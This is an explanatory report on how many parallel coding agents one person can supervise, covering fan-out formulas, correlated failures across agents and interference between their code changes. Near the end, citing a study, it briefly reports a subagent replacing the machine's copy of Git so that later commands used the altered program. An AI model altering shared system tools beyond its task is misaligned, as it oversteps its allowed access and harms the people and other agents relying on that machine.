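# Correlated failures and interference among parallel language-model agents

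## How many agents one person can supervise if they fail independently

A coding agent is a language model, called the base model, that reads files, edits code and runs tests in a loop to complete a software task. Software called the harness gives the model its tools and standing instructions, and returns the result of each action before the model chooses the next. A developer can run several sessions of one agent at the same time, each in its own window with its own task. These sessions usually share a base model, a harness and a codebase.

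That code lives in a repository, a folder where a version-control system such as Git records the history of changes. To change the code, a programmer or an agent opens a branch, a separate line of changes that starts from the code's current state. Merging brings the branch back into the main line. Git combines edits to different lines automatically, but when both branches have changed the same lines, it stops and somebody has to choose what to keep. Many teams review changes before merging them. The author submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes, and a colleague reads it before accepting it. Agents working on one machine can also each have a worktree, a separate working directory and branch of the same repository, so that they do not write to the same copies of the files.

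In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers in their own organization, Microsoft Research, who regularly ran agents in parallel. Eight of them usually had three sessions open, and most stayed between two and four. The most sessions each had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who handed small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions. They mostly started a second session because they were waiting on the first. In a separate trial, 16 developers each had 20 minutes to finish six small tickets. On average, they ran 2.31 agents at their peak with ordinary tools and 3.25 with a dashboard that showed which agent needed their attention.

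### Fan-out

Well before coding agents existed, roboticists asked how many machines one person can run. The formula in general use comes from a group at Brigham Young University in the early 2000s. It gives fan-out, the number of machines one person can keep working, based on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person spends on it each time it needs attention.

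The earliest version, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, published in 2003, starts from the share of a person's time that a single robot takes up:

attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

A robot that takes up a quarter of somebody's time leaves room for three more like it. Fan-out is therefore one divided by the attention demand:

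fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derived the same expression differently. After the operator attends to one robot, it can run alone for its neglect time. During that time, the operator can attend to a number of other robots equal to neglect time divided by interaction time. The added 1 counts the first robot. For a team whose members differ, they replaced the single ratio with a check that each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. An agent that can run alone for only 15 minutes fails that check if two others need 10 minutes of attention each, however long those two can run alone.

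In 2004 Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave a formula with no added 1:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it. They linked it to neglect time through the overlap, the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also working:

activity time = overlap × interaction time + neglect time

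Dividing by interaction time gives fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + overlap. The two formulas agree when the overlap is 1, as it nearly is for a car, which moves while its driver steers. They differ by one machine when the overlap is 0, as it is for a factory robot that stands still during setup.

The two formulas count different things. Suppose six agents take turns, and each stops while the person answers its question. Six agents are in the rotation, but only five are running at any moment, because the sixth is waiting for its answer. The neglect-time formula gives the number in the rotation, and the activity-time formula gives the number running. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving people more robots than they could use and averaging how many were active. Someone deciding how many sessions to open wants the number in the rotation, so the neglect-time formula, with its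 added 1, is the relevant one here.

### What the two times mean for a coding agent

A coding agent's neglect time runs from when the developer turns away until the agent next needs them. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed said they returned to an agent when it finished, asked for clarification, hit an error, or took longer than it should have. Of these events, they most often missed questions and errors. If an agent asks a question and the developer doesn't answer for ten minutes, those ten minutes don't count as neglect time.

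Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into four parts: looking over all the robots and picking one, recovering its context, working out what it should do, and telling it. One of the Microsoft developers came back from another window and "couldn't even remember what I had told Copilot", and the minutes spent finding out count as interaction time. Olsen and Wood's first two parts take longer as the number of machines grows, so an interaction time measured with one agent is likely to be too low for six.

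Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user. They put a simulated robot at a random place in a maze, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. The times were consistently too long, because users could see a dead end coming and redirected the robot before it got there. Users also distrusted the robots and set them shorter goals than the robots could have managed. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which they could measure during actual use.

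They used that measure in races among eight people at a time, each with 18 robots available. Fan-out averaged 1.46 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 for robots that bounced off and tried again, and 5.11 for robots that planned a path around what they could see. Thinning out the obstacles raised the last figure to 9.09. Slowing the robots down also raised fan-out, because a slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle. For the simplest type, fan-out rose from 0.89 at the highest speed tested to 2.54 at a third of that speed. Slow coding agents will likewise let one person run more of them without getting more work done, so fan-out should not be read as a measure of output.

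### Where independence enters

Crandall and colleagues restricted their formula to independent robots, which a footnote defines as robots that cannot do each other's jobs and whose performance does not depend on one another's. The assumption matters most when they predict how a whole team will perform, because they measure each kind of robot separately and add up the average performances. They write that this summation "indicates that we assume independence of the robots".

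Crandall and colleagues then tested the prediction on a task that slightly broke the assumption of independence, because any robot could collect any goal. Thirteen people supplied the measurements for two ways of controlling a robot, and another 24 each ran a team of three simulated robots that had to collect nine goals in a maze. The predicted and actual times agreed closely in simple mazes. In complex ones, teams made up wholly or mostly of robots that needed an instruction at every junction finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators, badly overloaded, had placed the robots in different regions and waited for a goal to appear near one of them, ignoring the others. Dependence between the tasks helped here, and the ranking of the different teams still came out almost as predicted. This is weak reassurance for software, where one agent can break what another has built, and the study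 left teams of interdependent robots to future work.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, included a link between robots in their diagram of a team. They acknowledged that interactions between robots could matter a great deal, but set the link aside because it has no effect when tasks are independent, "as we assume in this paper".

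In the early experiments, robots got in each other's way. Olsen and Goodrich noted that if all the robots start in one corner, few can get moving because they "run into each other". Olsen and Wood had the same crowding in their first trials and got rid of it by spreading the robots around the edge of the maze. This was reasonable for studying the interface, but it means that the fan-out figures quoted above come from runs that the experimenters had set up to keep the robots apart.

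The fan-out formula also assumes that each machine asks for help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. It uses only averages, which don't show whether requests arrive one after another or all together. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robotics paper, provides a current example of the calculation. From runs with a single robot, it estimates that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but adds that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". Independent machines sometimes need help at the same time by chance, so the independent baseline has to include those overlaps.

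### Too high or too low?

Researchers have disagreed about whether fan-out estimates are too high or too low. In *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2006), Mau and Dolan objected that the formula ignores the possibility that several robots, or even all of them, need help at once. They simulated 25 robots that each asked for help once, at a random time within a neglect time of 180 units, and counted how many requests one operator could finish in that span. With requests of about 15 units, the ratio of neglect time to request time is 12. An operator who took requests in order of arrival finished 10.88 on average, and one who followed a scheduling rule that favors short requests finished 11.55.

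The gap widened when the requests varied in length. For a mixture of requests averaging 5, 25 and 45 units, the ratio is 7.2; handling requests in order of arrival gave 6.60, and the scheduling rule gave 11.06. Mau and Dolan concluded from later simulations that the largest team a person can manage always equals or exceeds fan-out, so fan-out is a lower bound in practice (*Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, 2007). Mau's thesis, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2007), draws the same conclusion.

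*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) compared the two most common fan-out models with what operators achieved in experiments, and found that both models overestimated it. They argue that this happens because neglect time mixes up how long the robot can manage by itself with how long the person believes it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the more the person misjudges that ability, the further the achieved number falls below the limit. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports that the older models also overestimated fan-out across three experiments, and *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirms in a different test setting that the new model is more accurate.

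The 2006 simulation conflicts with the experiments less than it seems to, because its operator knew how long every request would take, followed the recommended order, and never checked on a robot that was working properly. Part of the gain came from postponing long requests, which increases the number finished in a fixed time but leaves some robots waiting a long time. Such a simulation shows how much work an ideal scheduler could handle in a day. The experiments are a better guide for someone supervising agents in six terminal windows, and they imply that fan-out is an upper limit on the number of agents one person can supervise.

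The study by Crandall and Cummings suggests why people fall short. Twelve participants ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute missions, and performance peaked somewhere between four and six robots. As teams grew, operators became worse at picking the robot that most needed them. With small teams, they used their spare time to micromanage, which shortened the neglect periods, so the neglect-time formula gave different answers depending on the size of the team measured. It reached the observed range only with measurements from the six- and eight-robot teams. A modified formula that adds waiting time to interaction time in the denominator gave steadier predictions, but they were too low. None of the four methods they compared predicted the observed number consistently. A developer who wants usable figures should therefore time real sessions with about as many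 agents as they intend to run, and count neglect time as ending when they actually stepped in.

### A baseline of six agents

Suppose a developer has done this and found that each agent works acceptably for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention (round numbers, to keep the arithmetic simple). Fan-out is then 50/10 + 1 = 6.

Each agent needs help for 10 minutes of every 60-minute cycle, so six agents need, on average, all of one person's attention. One of the Microsoft developers described something close to this, saying that with five or six sessions going they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

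If the agents need help independently, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a given number of them need it at the same time. For *k* agents out of six, that chance is the number of ways to choose *k* agents from six, times (1/6) to the power *k*, times (5/6) to the power 6 − *k*.

| Agents needing help at once | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.5% |
| 1 | 40.2% |
| 2 | 20.1% |
| 3 | 5.4% |
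| 4 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.06% |
| 6 | 0.002% |

Three or more agents need help at the same time about 6% of the time, or half an hour in an eight-hour day. All six need help at once only 1/46,656 of the time (1/6⁶), or about one minute in 97 working days. A developer who believed this table could reasonably ignore that case.

The table is somewhat optimistic even for independent agents because it assumes that help arrives immediately. No agent needs help for a third of the time, but the developer cannot use that time to deal with later requests, and for a fifth of the time two agents need help at once. One of the two has to wait, which lengthens its cycle and raises the share of time it spends stopped above one sixth. Six agents is therefore the most that the averages allow, and a developer who wants to keep agents from waiting would run fewer, even before allowing for any connection between them.

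The agents' failures can be correlated without changing any of these averages. In the extreme case, all six agents always need help at the same time. Each still needs help one sixth of the time, so the average demand is still one person's attention and fan-out is still six. But all six are now stuck at once for one moment in six instead of one in 46,656, and the supervisor has nothing to do the rest of the time. Real agents fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, and the number a person can supervise in practice, the supervision capacity, depends on where they fall.

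### Two ways of departing from the baseline

Even agents that never touch each other's work can have correlated failures, meaning that they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. These failures usually have a common cause, such as a weakness in the base model or a mistake in instructions that all the agents receive. Sharing instructions is common. Six of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had written their preferences into pipelines and text files that they reused from session to session. A mistake in one of these files, like an outdated command for running the tests, would reach every session that loads it.

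Interference, by contrast, requires something shared, most often the code, through which one agent's work spoils, blocks or duplicates another's. Long and colleagues illustrate it with two tickets for a support portal, one to fix the pagination of a list and one to add an export function. The tickets look unrelated, but both require changes to the same file, so the agents can interfere with each other even if each does its own task competently. Before their trial, Long and colleagues surveyed the 16 participants, and 14 reported overlapping or conflicting edits. One developer interviewed earlier had found that reconciling overlapping work in one repository took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.

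One way to distinguish correlated failures from interference is to imagine moving each agent to its own unconnected project while keeping the base model, harness and instructions the same. Failures would still be correlated because the agents would still share their common cause, but the agents could no longer interfere with each other's work. The projects must be completely separate for this test to work, since two agents on different projects can still interfere if they write to the same test database.

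Common causes and interference also affect the fan-out calculation differently. A common cause can change how requests bunch together without changing any agent's average neglect time or interaction time, so timing one agent alone will not reveal it. Interference changes those averages. When an agent has to stop because another agent has rewritten the function it was calling, its neglect time is shorter than it was alone, and the developer spends longer on each interaction sorting out the damage. Both averages can get worse with every agent added, in which case the example's estimate of six, computed from agents that worked undisturbed, was too high.

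## Measuring whether agents fail together

Testing whether two agents' failures are correlated requires counting how often each agent fails and how often they fail together. The separate rates are not enough, because the same two rates can occur with very different amounts of overlap.

### Joint failure of two agents

If one agent fails with probability *p*₁ and another with probability *p*₂, the probability that both fail is

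joint failure = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the rate at which the agents would all fail if they failed independently. The second depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between the agents' failures, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. The agents fail independently when ρ is 0 and fail together more often than independent agents would when it is positive.

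Suppose one agent fails on 10% of tasks and another on 5%. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.5% of tasks. The joint failure rate is highest when the second agent fails only on tasks where the first also fails, which makes it 5%, ten times the rate under independence.

Even at that extreme, ρ is only 0.69, because half of the first agent's failures happen on tasks where the second succeeds. Two agents can reach a correlation of 1 only if their failure rates are equal. If these two agents never failed together, ρ would be −0.08, which looks like almost no correlation. ρ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both agents' failure rates.

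In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave pairs of agents 6,000 tasks in each of three conditions. The first agent in each pair handed its work to the second, and a program scored every result as a pass or a failure. When both agents ran the same model, they failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%, which gives a correlation (ρ) of 0.92.

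Some of that overlap could come from the handoff, since bad work from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also gave each task separately to two copies of the model that had no contact. Of the tasks that at least one copy failed, both failed 83% to 85%.

In the other two conditions, Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one agent in the handoff. With a weaker model from the same company, ρ was 0.75, and with a model from a different company it was 0.82. The higher value doesn't necessarily mean that changing companies makes failures more correlated, because the weaker model failed on 51% of tasks, which by itself limited ρ to at most 0.79. The other pair could have reached 0.98. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore prefer the odds ratio, which divides the odds that one agent fails when the other fails by the odds that it fails when the other succeeds. Different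 failure rates don't cap the odds ratio, and the two pairs' odds ratios did not differ significantly.

### Uneven difficulty is enough

Agents can fail together without sharing a model or having any contact, simply because some tasks are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for human programmers. They wanted to know how much safety an aircraft, for example, would gain from running several independently written versions of the same program. (John Knight and Nancy Leveson's experiments later found that such versions do fail together.)

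For each input *x*, Eckhardt and Lee defined θ(*x*) as the proportion of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it. They then imagined picking two versions at random, independently of each other, and running both on an input that was also picked at random. On a given input, both versions fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

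If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be the square of the average failure probability, so the variance is the excess. It is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each come up tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

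The effect is much larger when difficulty is very uneven. Suppose that agents fail 80% of the time on a hard tenth of tasks and 2% of the time on the rest. Each agent's overall failure rate is 9.8%, so if the agents were independent, two of them would fail together on about 1% of tasks. The actual figure is

0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.4%

That corresponds to a ρ of 0.62, although on any single task the two agents fail independently. Six agents would all fail on 2.6% of tasks, compared with less than one in a million if their failures were independent across the whole set of tasks.

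Versions can still fail together when failure rates are low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a version fails on average on 2 inputs in 10,000, and all the failures fall within about 1% of the inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would be wrong less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs are harder than others, reaching that rate takes 17 versions. Their result is an average over all possible pairs of versions, so two particular versions may fail on different inputs without contradicting it.

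Repeated runs of one coding agent also tend to fail on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, with automated tests to check each fix. One agent, using the model Devstral 2 in a minimal harness, solved 63.5% of tasks in an average run. If its failures had been independent across runs, five runs would all have failed on 0.6% of tasks and all succeeded on 10%. Instead, all five failed on 23.8% and all succeeded on 49.1%. Runs often had the same outcome even though their text often diverged within the first few percent.

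*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports results that varied even more across tasks. A small model attempted 231 tasks 20 times each, using five versions of its prompt. The choice of prompt made no detectable difference to its success rate, which was between 22% and 25%. If every run had that chance of success independently, about one task would remain unsolved after 20 attempts. The model never solved 135 of the tasks and solved 13 every time.

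Researchers don't always describe repeated runs of one model as correlated. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, write that independent samples from one model have zero correlation by construction. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) attributes a positive correlation between such samples to differences in question difficulty. Both can be right, because repeated attempts at one fixed question are independent, but attempts across a set of questions are correlated when some questions are harder than others. The difference appears in Bertalanič and Fortuna's own measurements, where copies of a model that had not yet communicated agreed at a level of 0.97 on a hard multiple-choice test (1 is complete agreement).

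### More than two agents

Someone running six agents also wants to know how often all six fail at once, which the correlations between pairs don't determine. Suppose that three agents, A, B and C, each fail half the time, and that A and B fail independently. The table shows two possible rules for when C fails. All four rows are equally likely.

| A | B | C, first rule | C, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
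| fails | fails | succeeds | fails |
| fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds |
| succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

Under either rule, C fails half the time, and any two of the three agents fail together a quarter of the time. This is the rate for independent failures, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the three never all fail together under the first rule, and they all fail together a quarter of the time under the second. If they were fully independent, all three would fail together one eighth of the time.

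These rules are artificial, but the gap can also appear when agents are positively correlated. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two cases in which each of three agents succeeds on 60% of tasks and any two both succeed on 46.5%. All three fail on 20% of tasks in one case and on 27% in the other. The range of possible values can be narrower in real data. For four agents that shared a model, tested on 717 tasks, the individual and pairwise success rates implied that all four succeed on between 50.8% and 55.7% of tasks. Adding the rates for groups of three narrowed the range to 52.7–53.4%. Pairwise rates can therefore give a fair estimate, but the only sure way to find the all-fail rate, the share of tasks on which every agent fails, is to count those tasks.

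Many papers summarize correlation in a group as an effective number of agents:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling. The average of *n* independent results with equal variance has 1/*n* the variance of a single result. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The effective number is how many independent results would give an average with that variance. For six agents with a correlation of 0.3, it is 6/2.5 = 2.4. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ when all pairs are equally correlated, so at a correlation of 0.3 even a thousand agents count as fewer than 3.4 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models had an effective number of 2.18.

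The effective number describes how much information an average or a vote contains and how widely the number of failing agents varies. Correlation raises the variance of the number of failures by the same factor by which it lowers the effective number. The effective number does not measure output, since six agents with an effective number of 2.4 still finish as many tasks, on average, as six independent agents with the same failure rates.

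The effective number of independent agents does not show how often all agents fail together. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model of a common cause, in which all agents share a single outcome with probability ρ and otherwise act independently. If each of six agents fails 10% of the time and ρ is 0.3, all six fail together 3% of the time. Treating them as 2.4 independent agents would underestimate this rate as 0.1 to the power 2.4, or 0.4%.

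*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that correlations between agents varied with the model family, the benchmark and how the agents communicated, so ρ is not a fixed property of a model. Eckhardt and Lee had earlier doubted that a single coefficient could describe how versions of a program fail together, because the chance of a joint failure varies from one input to the next.

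### Coding agents on the same tasks

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), the largest comparison of complete coding agents, analyzed the results of 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents combined 14 base models with eight harnesses, and their solve rates ranged from 15.1% to 79.2%. All 19 agents failed 55 of the tasks, and all 19 solved 29. If the agents had failed independently, each at its own overall rate, the chance of finding even one task that all 19 failed would have been about one in 100,000.

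Mehtiyev and Assunção also measured how often two agents agreed on a task, meaning that both solved it or both failed. Agents with the same recent base model but different harnesses agreed on 85% to 93% of tasks, while agents with the same harness but different models agreed on 47% to 88%. Mehtiyev and Assunção concluded that which tasks an agent solves depends much more on the base model than on the harness.

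These percentages include shared successes, which are common among good agents even if they are independent. If two agents solve shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the tasks, their agreement by chance is

chance agreement = *s*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)

Agreement also has an upper limit. If one agent solves 20 percentage points more tasks than another, their outcomes can match on at most 80% of tasks. The table below compares the reported agreement with both values, which are calculated from the published solve rates.

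| Agents compared | Reported agreement | Expected by chance | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 in two harnesses | 93% | 67% | 99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet in three harnesses | 85–88% | 57–61% | 90–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in two harnesses | 71% | 49% | 81% |
| Six models in the harness SWE-agent | 47–85% | 38–69% | 49–98% |
| Six models in the harness OpenHands | 66–88% | 48–62% | 69–99% |

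For the two agents using Claude Opus 4.5, 93% agreement corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of about 0.79. Both failed on roughly 18% of tasks, compared with the 4.5% expected if their failures were independent. When either failed, the other failed more than 80% of the time. For the two agents using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation was about 0.47. Agreement rose partly because newer models succeed more often, but the correlation also rose.

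The low agreement figures for different models need the same care. The best and worst models in SWE-agent solved 66.6% and 15.1% of tasks, so they could agree on at most 48.5%. The lowest reported agreement, 47%, is close to this pair's maximum. The stronger model solved nearly all the tasks that the weaker one solved.

Agents that share a model also tend to have similar solve rates, which makes high agreement more likely. The raw percentages therefore exaggerate how much the base model matters. At least one pair of different models in OpenHands agreed on 88% of tasks, the same rate as agents running Claude 4 Sonnet in different harnesses. A fairer comparison would use pairs of different models that have similar solve rates. Mehtiyev and Assunção also had only one run of each agent on each task, so some of the disagreement is due to chance.

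In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared the individual tests that programs failed on the same task. If two programs independently fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of the same *T* tests, they will share *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures on average. For example, programs that fail 10 and 5 of 50 tests would share an average of one failure. Across 224 programming problems and 12 models, programs shared far more failures than this. Nogueira and colleagues analyzed tests of unusual inputs separately from ordinary ones, to keep a few hard tests from creating most of the overlap. When they read the faulty code, they found that programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault, so counting shared failures can miss a common cause.

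### Making the same mistake

Two agents that both fail may produce the same wrong result or different ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

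Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. They also found more shared errors among more accurate models, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. A developer who chooses two strong models from different companies may therefore still get the same mistake from both, and comparing their answers will not reveal it.

These figures measure how similar the models' errors are when both fail. They don't measure how often both fail, so they can't replace ρ in the joint-failure formula. The percentages also probably don't apply to coding agents, because code can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, and one may be especially tempting.

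A faulty test question can also make agents appear to share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. Six of those seven questions were faulty, because either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Faulty questions don't explain shared errors in general, since most of the questions that all 37 models missed had a valid answer. But when every agent fails the same task, it is worth checking the task for errors before attributing the failure to the agents.

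### Agents with different tasks

All of these studies gave the agents the same tasks. A developer who supervises six agents usually gives them six different tasks, which removes the main source of the correlation. In the earlier example, where one task in ten was hard, two agents failed together 6.4% of the time because a hard task was hard for both. If each agent's task is instead picked separately, the difficulty of one task is unrelated to the difficulty of the other, and both agents fail about 1% of the time, as expected for independent failures. The values of 0.79 and 0.92 above would therefore greatly overstate how often agents with different tasks fail together.

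Some correlation remains if the tasks tend to be hard at the same time. For example, a developer might assign six tickets from the same database migration that all depend on one poorly documented module. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* provides some evidence of this. It reports that tasks from the same repository tended to succeed and fail together, so it also compared results across whole repositories.

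That finding may only mean that some repositories are harder than others. Someone who works in one repository all year faces roughly the same difficulty every day, and the failure rate measured there already includes it. For supervision, it matters whether failures cluster on particular days or among particular tasks, and comparing repositories can't show that.

Benchmarks also define failure differently than a supervisor would. In a benchmark, an agent fails if its final code doesn't pass the tests. A supervisor cares whether an agent needs attention, which may happen even on a task the agent eventually completes. An agent can also finish with wrong code without ever asking for help, so that the failure is only discovered during review. Two agents can thus have highly correlated test results and still ask for help at unrelated times.

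### Common causes that remain

Agents with different tasks can still fail together if something they all use is faulty. The main candidates are a defect in the base model, an outage or fault at the provider, a wrong shared instruction or setting, and a broken main branch.

The same model defect can appear on unrelated tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that no agent had solved, although the correct fix was short. In ten of them, the agents had misjudged where the fix belonged or how far it should reach, often by treating a symptom instead of its cause. Those ten tasks came from a web framework, a plotting library and an algebra system. Six agents with this weakness could make the same kind of mistake in six different parts of a codebase, although not necessarily at the same time.

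A fault at the model provider starts at a particular time and affects many sessions. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that a bug had degraded responses to a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 to September 4, 2025, with a greater effect in the last week. A second, unrelated bug affected Sonnet 4 and another model from August 26 to September 5, so the two bugs overlapped for about ten days. The incident affected both Anthropic's programming interface and Claude Code, its coding agent.

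Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three more faults, this time in the software around the model. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 and reversed the change on April 7. From March 26 to April 10, a bug discarded the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Someone with many sessions open is more likely to leave one idle for that long, so this bug probably affected people running parallel agents more than others.

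The third fault was a shared instruction, a line limiting the length of the agent's messages that Anthropic added to Claude Code's standing instructions on April 16. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When the company later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. A developer's own instruction file can cause the same kind of fault on a smaller scale, and it is usually tested less.

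Shared settings can cause the same failure across many different tasks. In one part of their study, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a model on 2,000 different tasks with fixed limits on its reasoning and output. It returned an empty response on 1,352 of them, or about two-thirds.

If someone merges a change that breaks the build, every agent that starts a branch from main inherits the problem. Agents working on unconnected projects would not share this cause of failure, so it borders on interference, particularly if one of the agents made the bad change. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested a related problem with chains of 20 requests from real repository histories, in which each request built on the agent's earlier work. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains, because later work rested on mistakes they had not noticed.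 The requests were sequential, so the experiment shows how an error carries forward but not how many parallel agents it would stop.

### How much correlation a common cause creates

Eckhardt and Lee's formula also applies to faults that come and go, with points in time in place of inputs. If two agents have separate tasks but share a failure rate that rises and falls, the probability that both fail at once exceeds the prediction under independence by the variance of that failure rate over time.

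Suppose that agents normally fail 10% of the time, and that on one day in ten a slight fault raises this to 13%. The resulting pairwise correlation, ρ, is less than 0.001. Suppose instead that a complete outage stops every agent 1% of the time. ρ is still only 0.08, but all six agents now fail together about 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, this would happen about two times in a million. A developer who looked only at ρ could easily dismiss the risk.

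Slight faults of the kind Anthropic described can make every agent a little worse for weeks without causing many simultaneous failures. They are also hard to notice. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March 2026 and at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback. An outage is obvious, and usually the developer can only wait. A wrong instruction file falls between these two cases. It takes a minute to correct, but the developer may then have to check everything the agents did while using it.

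There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Anthropic's incident reports show that common causes exist, but they don't include how many of one person's sessions failed at the same time, and they cover only problems serious enough for the company to investigate and publish. The benchmark studies recorded thousands of joint failures, almost all on shared tasks. None of them tracked when each of one developer's agents got stuck during a working day.

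A developer can collect this evidence by logging when each session starts and stops needing help. The developer can then count how often two, three or all of the agents needed help at once, and use those figures in place of the ones in the earlier table that assume independence. Recording why each session needed help would make it easier to tell common causes from coincidences. A short log is still likely to miss rare causes. If a fault occurs on one working day in a hundred, there is an 82% chance that it won't occur in a month of 20 working days.

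## Measuring how often agents' changes collide

A log of when agents need help shows how often they get stuck at the same time, but it leaves out much of the damage that one agent's work does to another's. Two agents can each finish a task and pass their tests without asking for help, yet their changes may still fail once combined. To measure interference, a developer has to test the changes both separately and together.

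### Four kinds of interference

A textual conflict occurs when Git cannot combine two sets of edits automatically, usually because both changed the same lines. Git finds these overlaps by comparing each branch with the latest commit (saved version of the code) they share. Git also reports a conflict when one branch edited a file that the other deleted, or when both added different files with the same name.

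In a semantic conflict, two changes each work alone and merge cleanly, but the combined code fails. For example, one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name in a different file. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013) separates merged code that fails to build from merged code that builds but fails its tests. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) adds conflicts that appear only when people use the finished system. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a conflict that no experimenter planted. A subagent (an agent that another agent starts) called a second subagent's module with an argument the module didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third subagent fixed it.

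Duplicated work produces no error at all. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 agent pull requests that projects had rejected, and in 142 cases the maintainers pointed to an existing pull request with the same change. This is a share of rejections, not of all agent work, and the earlier request need not have come from an agent. Pull requests also give an incomplete count, because, as Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, notes, a duplicate that an agent abandons never becomes one. (Sarkar's own figure of 78% duplicated work comes from simple scripted programs, not language models.)

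Agents can also clash over resources that their programs use while running. A worktree gives each agent its own files, but *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that the agents still share databases, external services and ports, the numbered addresses at which programs on a machine accept connections. If two agents start the same application on one port, the second may fail to start, or its tests may reach the first agent's version. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two subagents that each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their test data. One then unknowingly continued working with the other's data. In another run, a subagent replaced the machine's copy of Git, and later commands in that run used the altered program.

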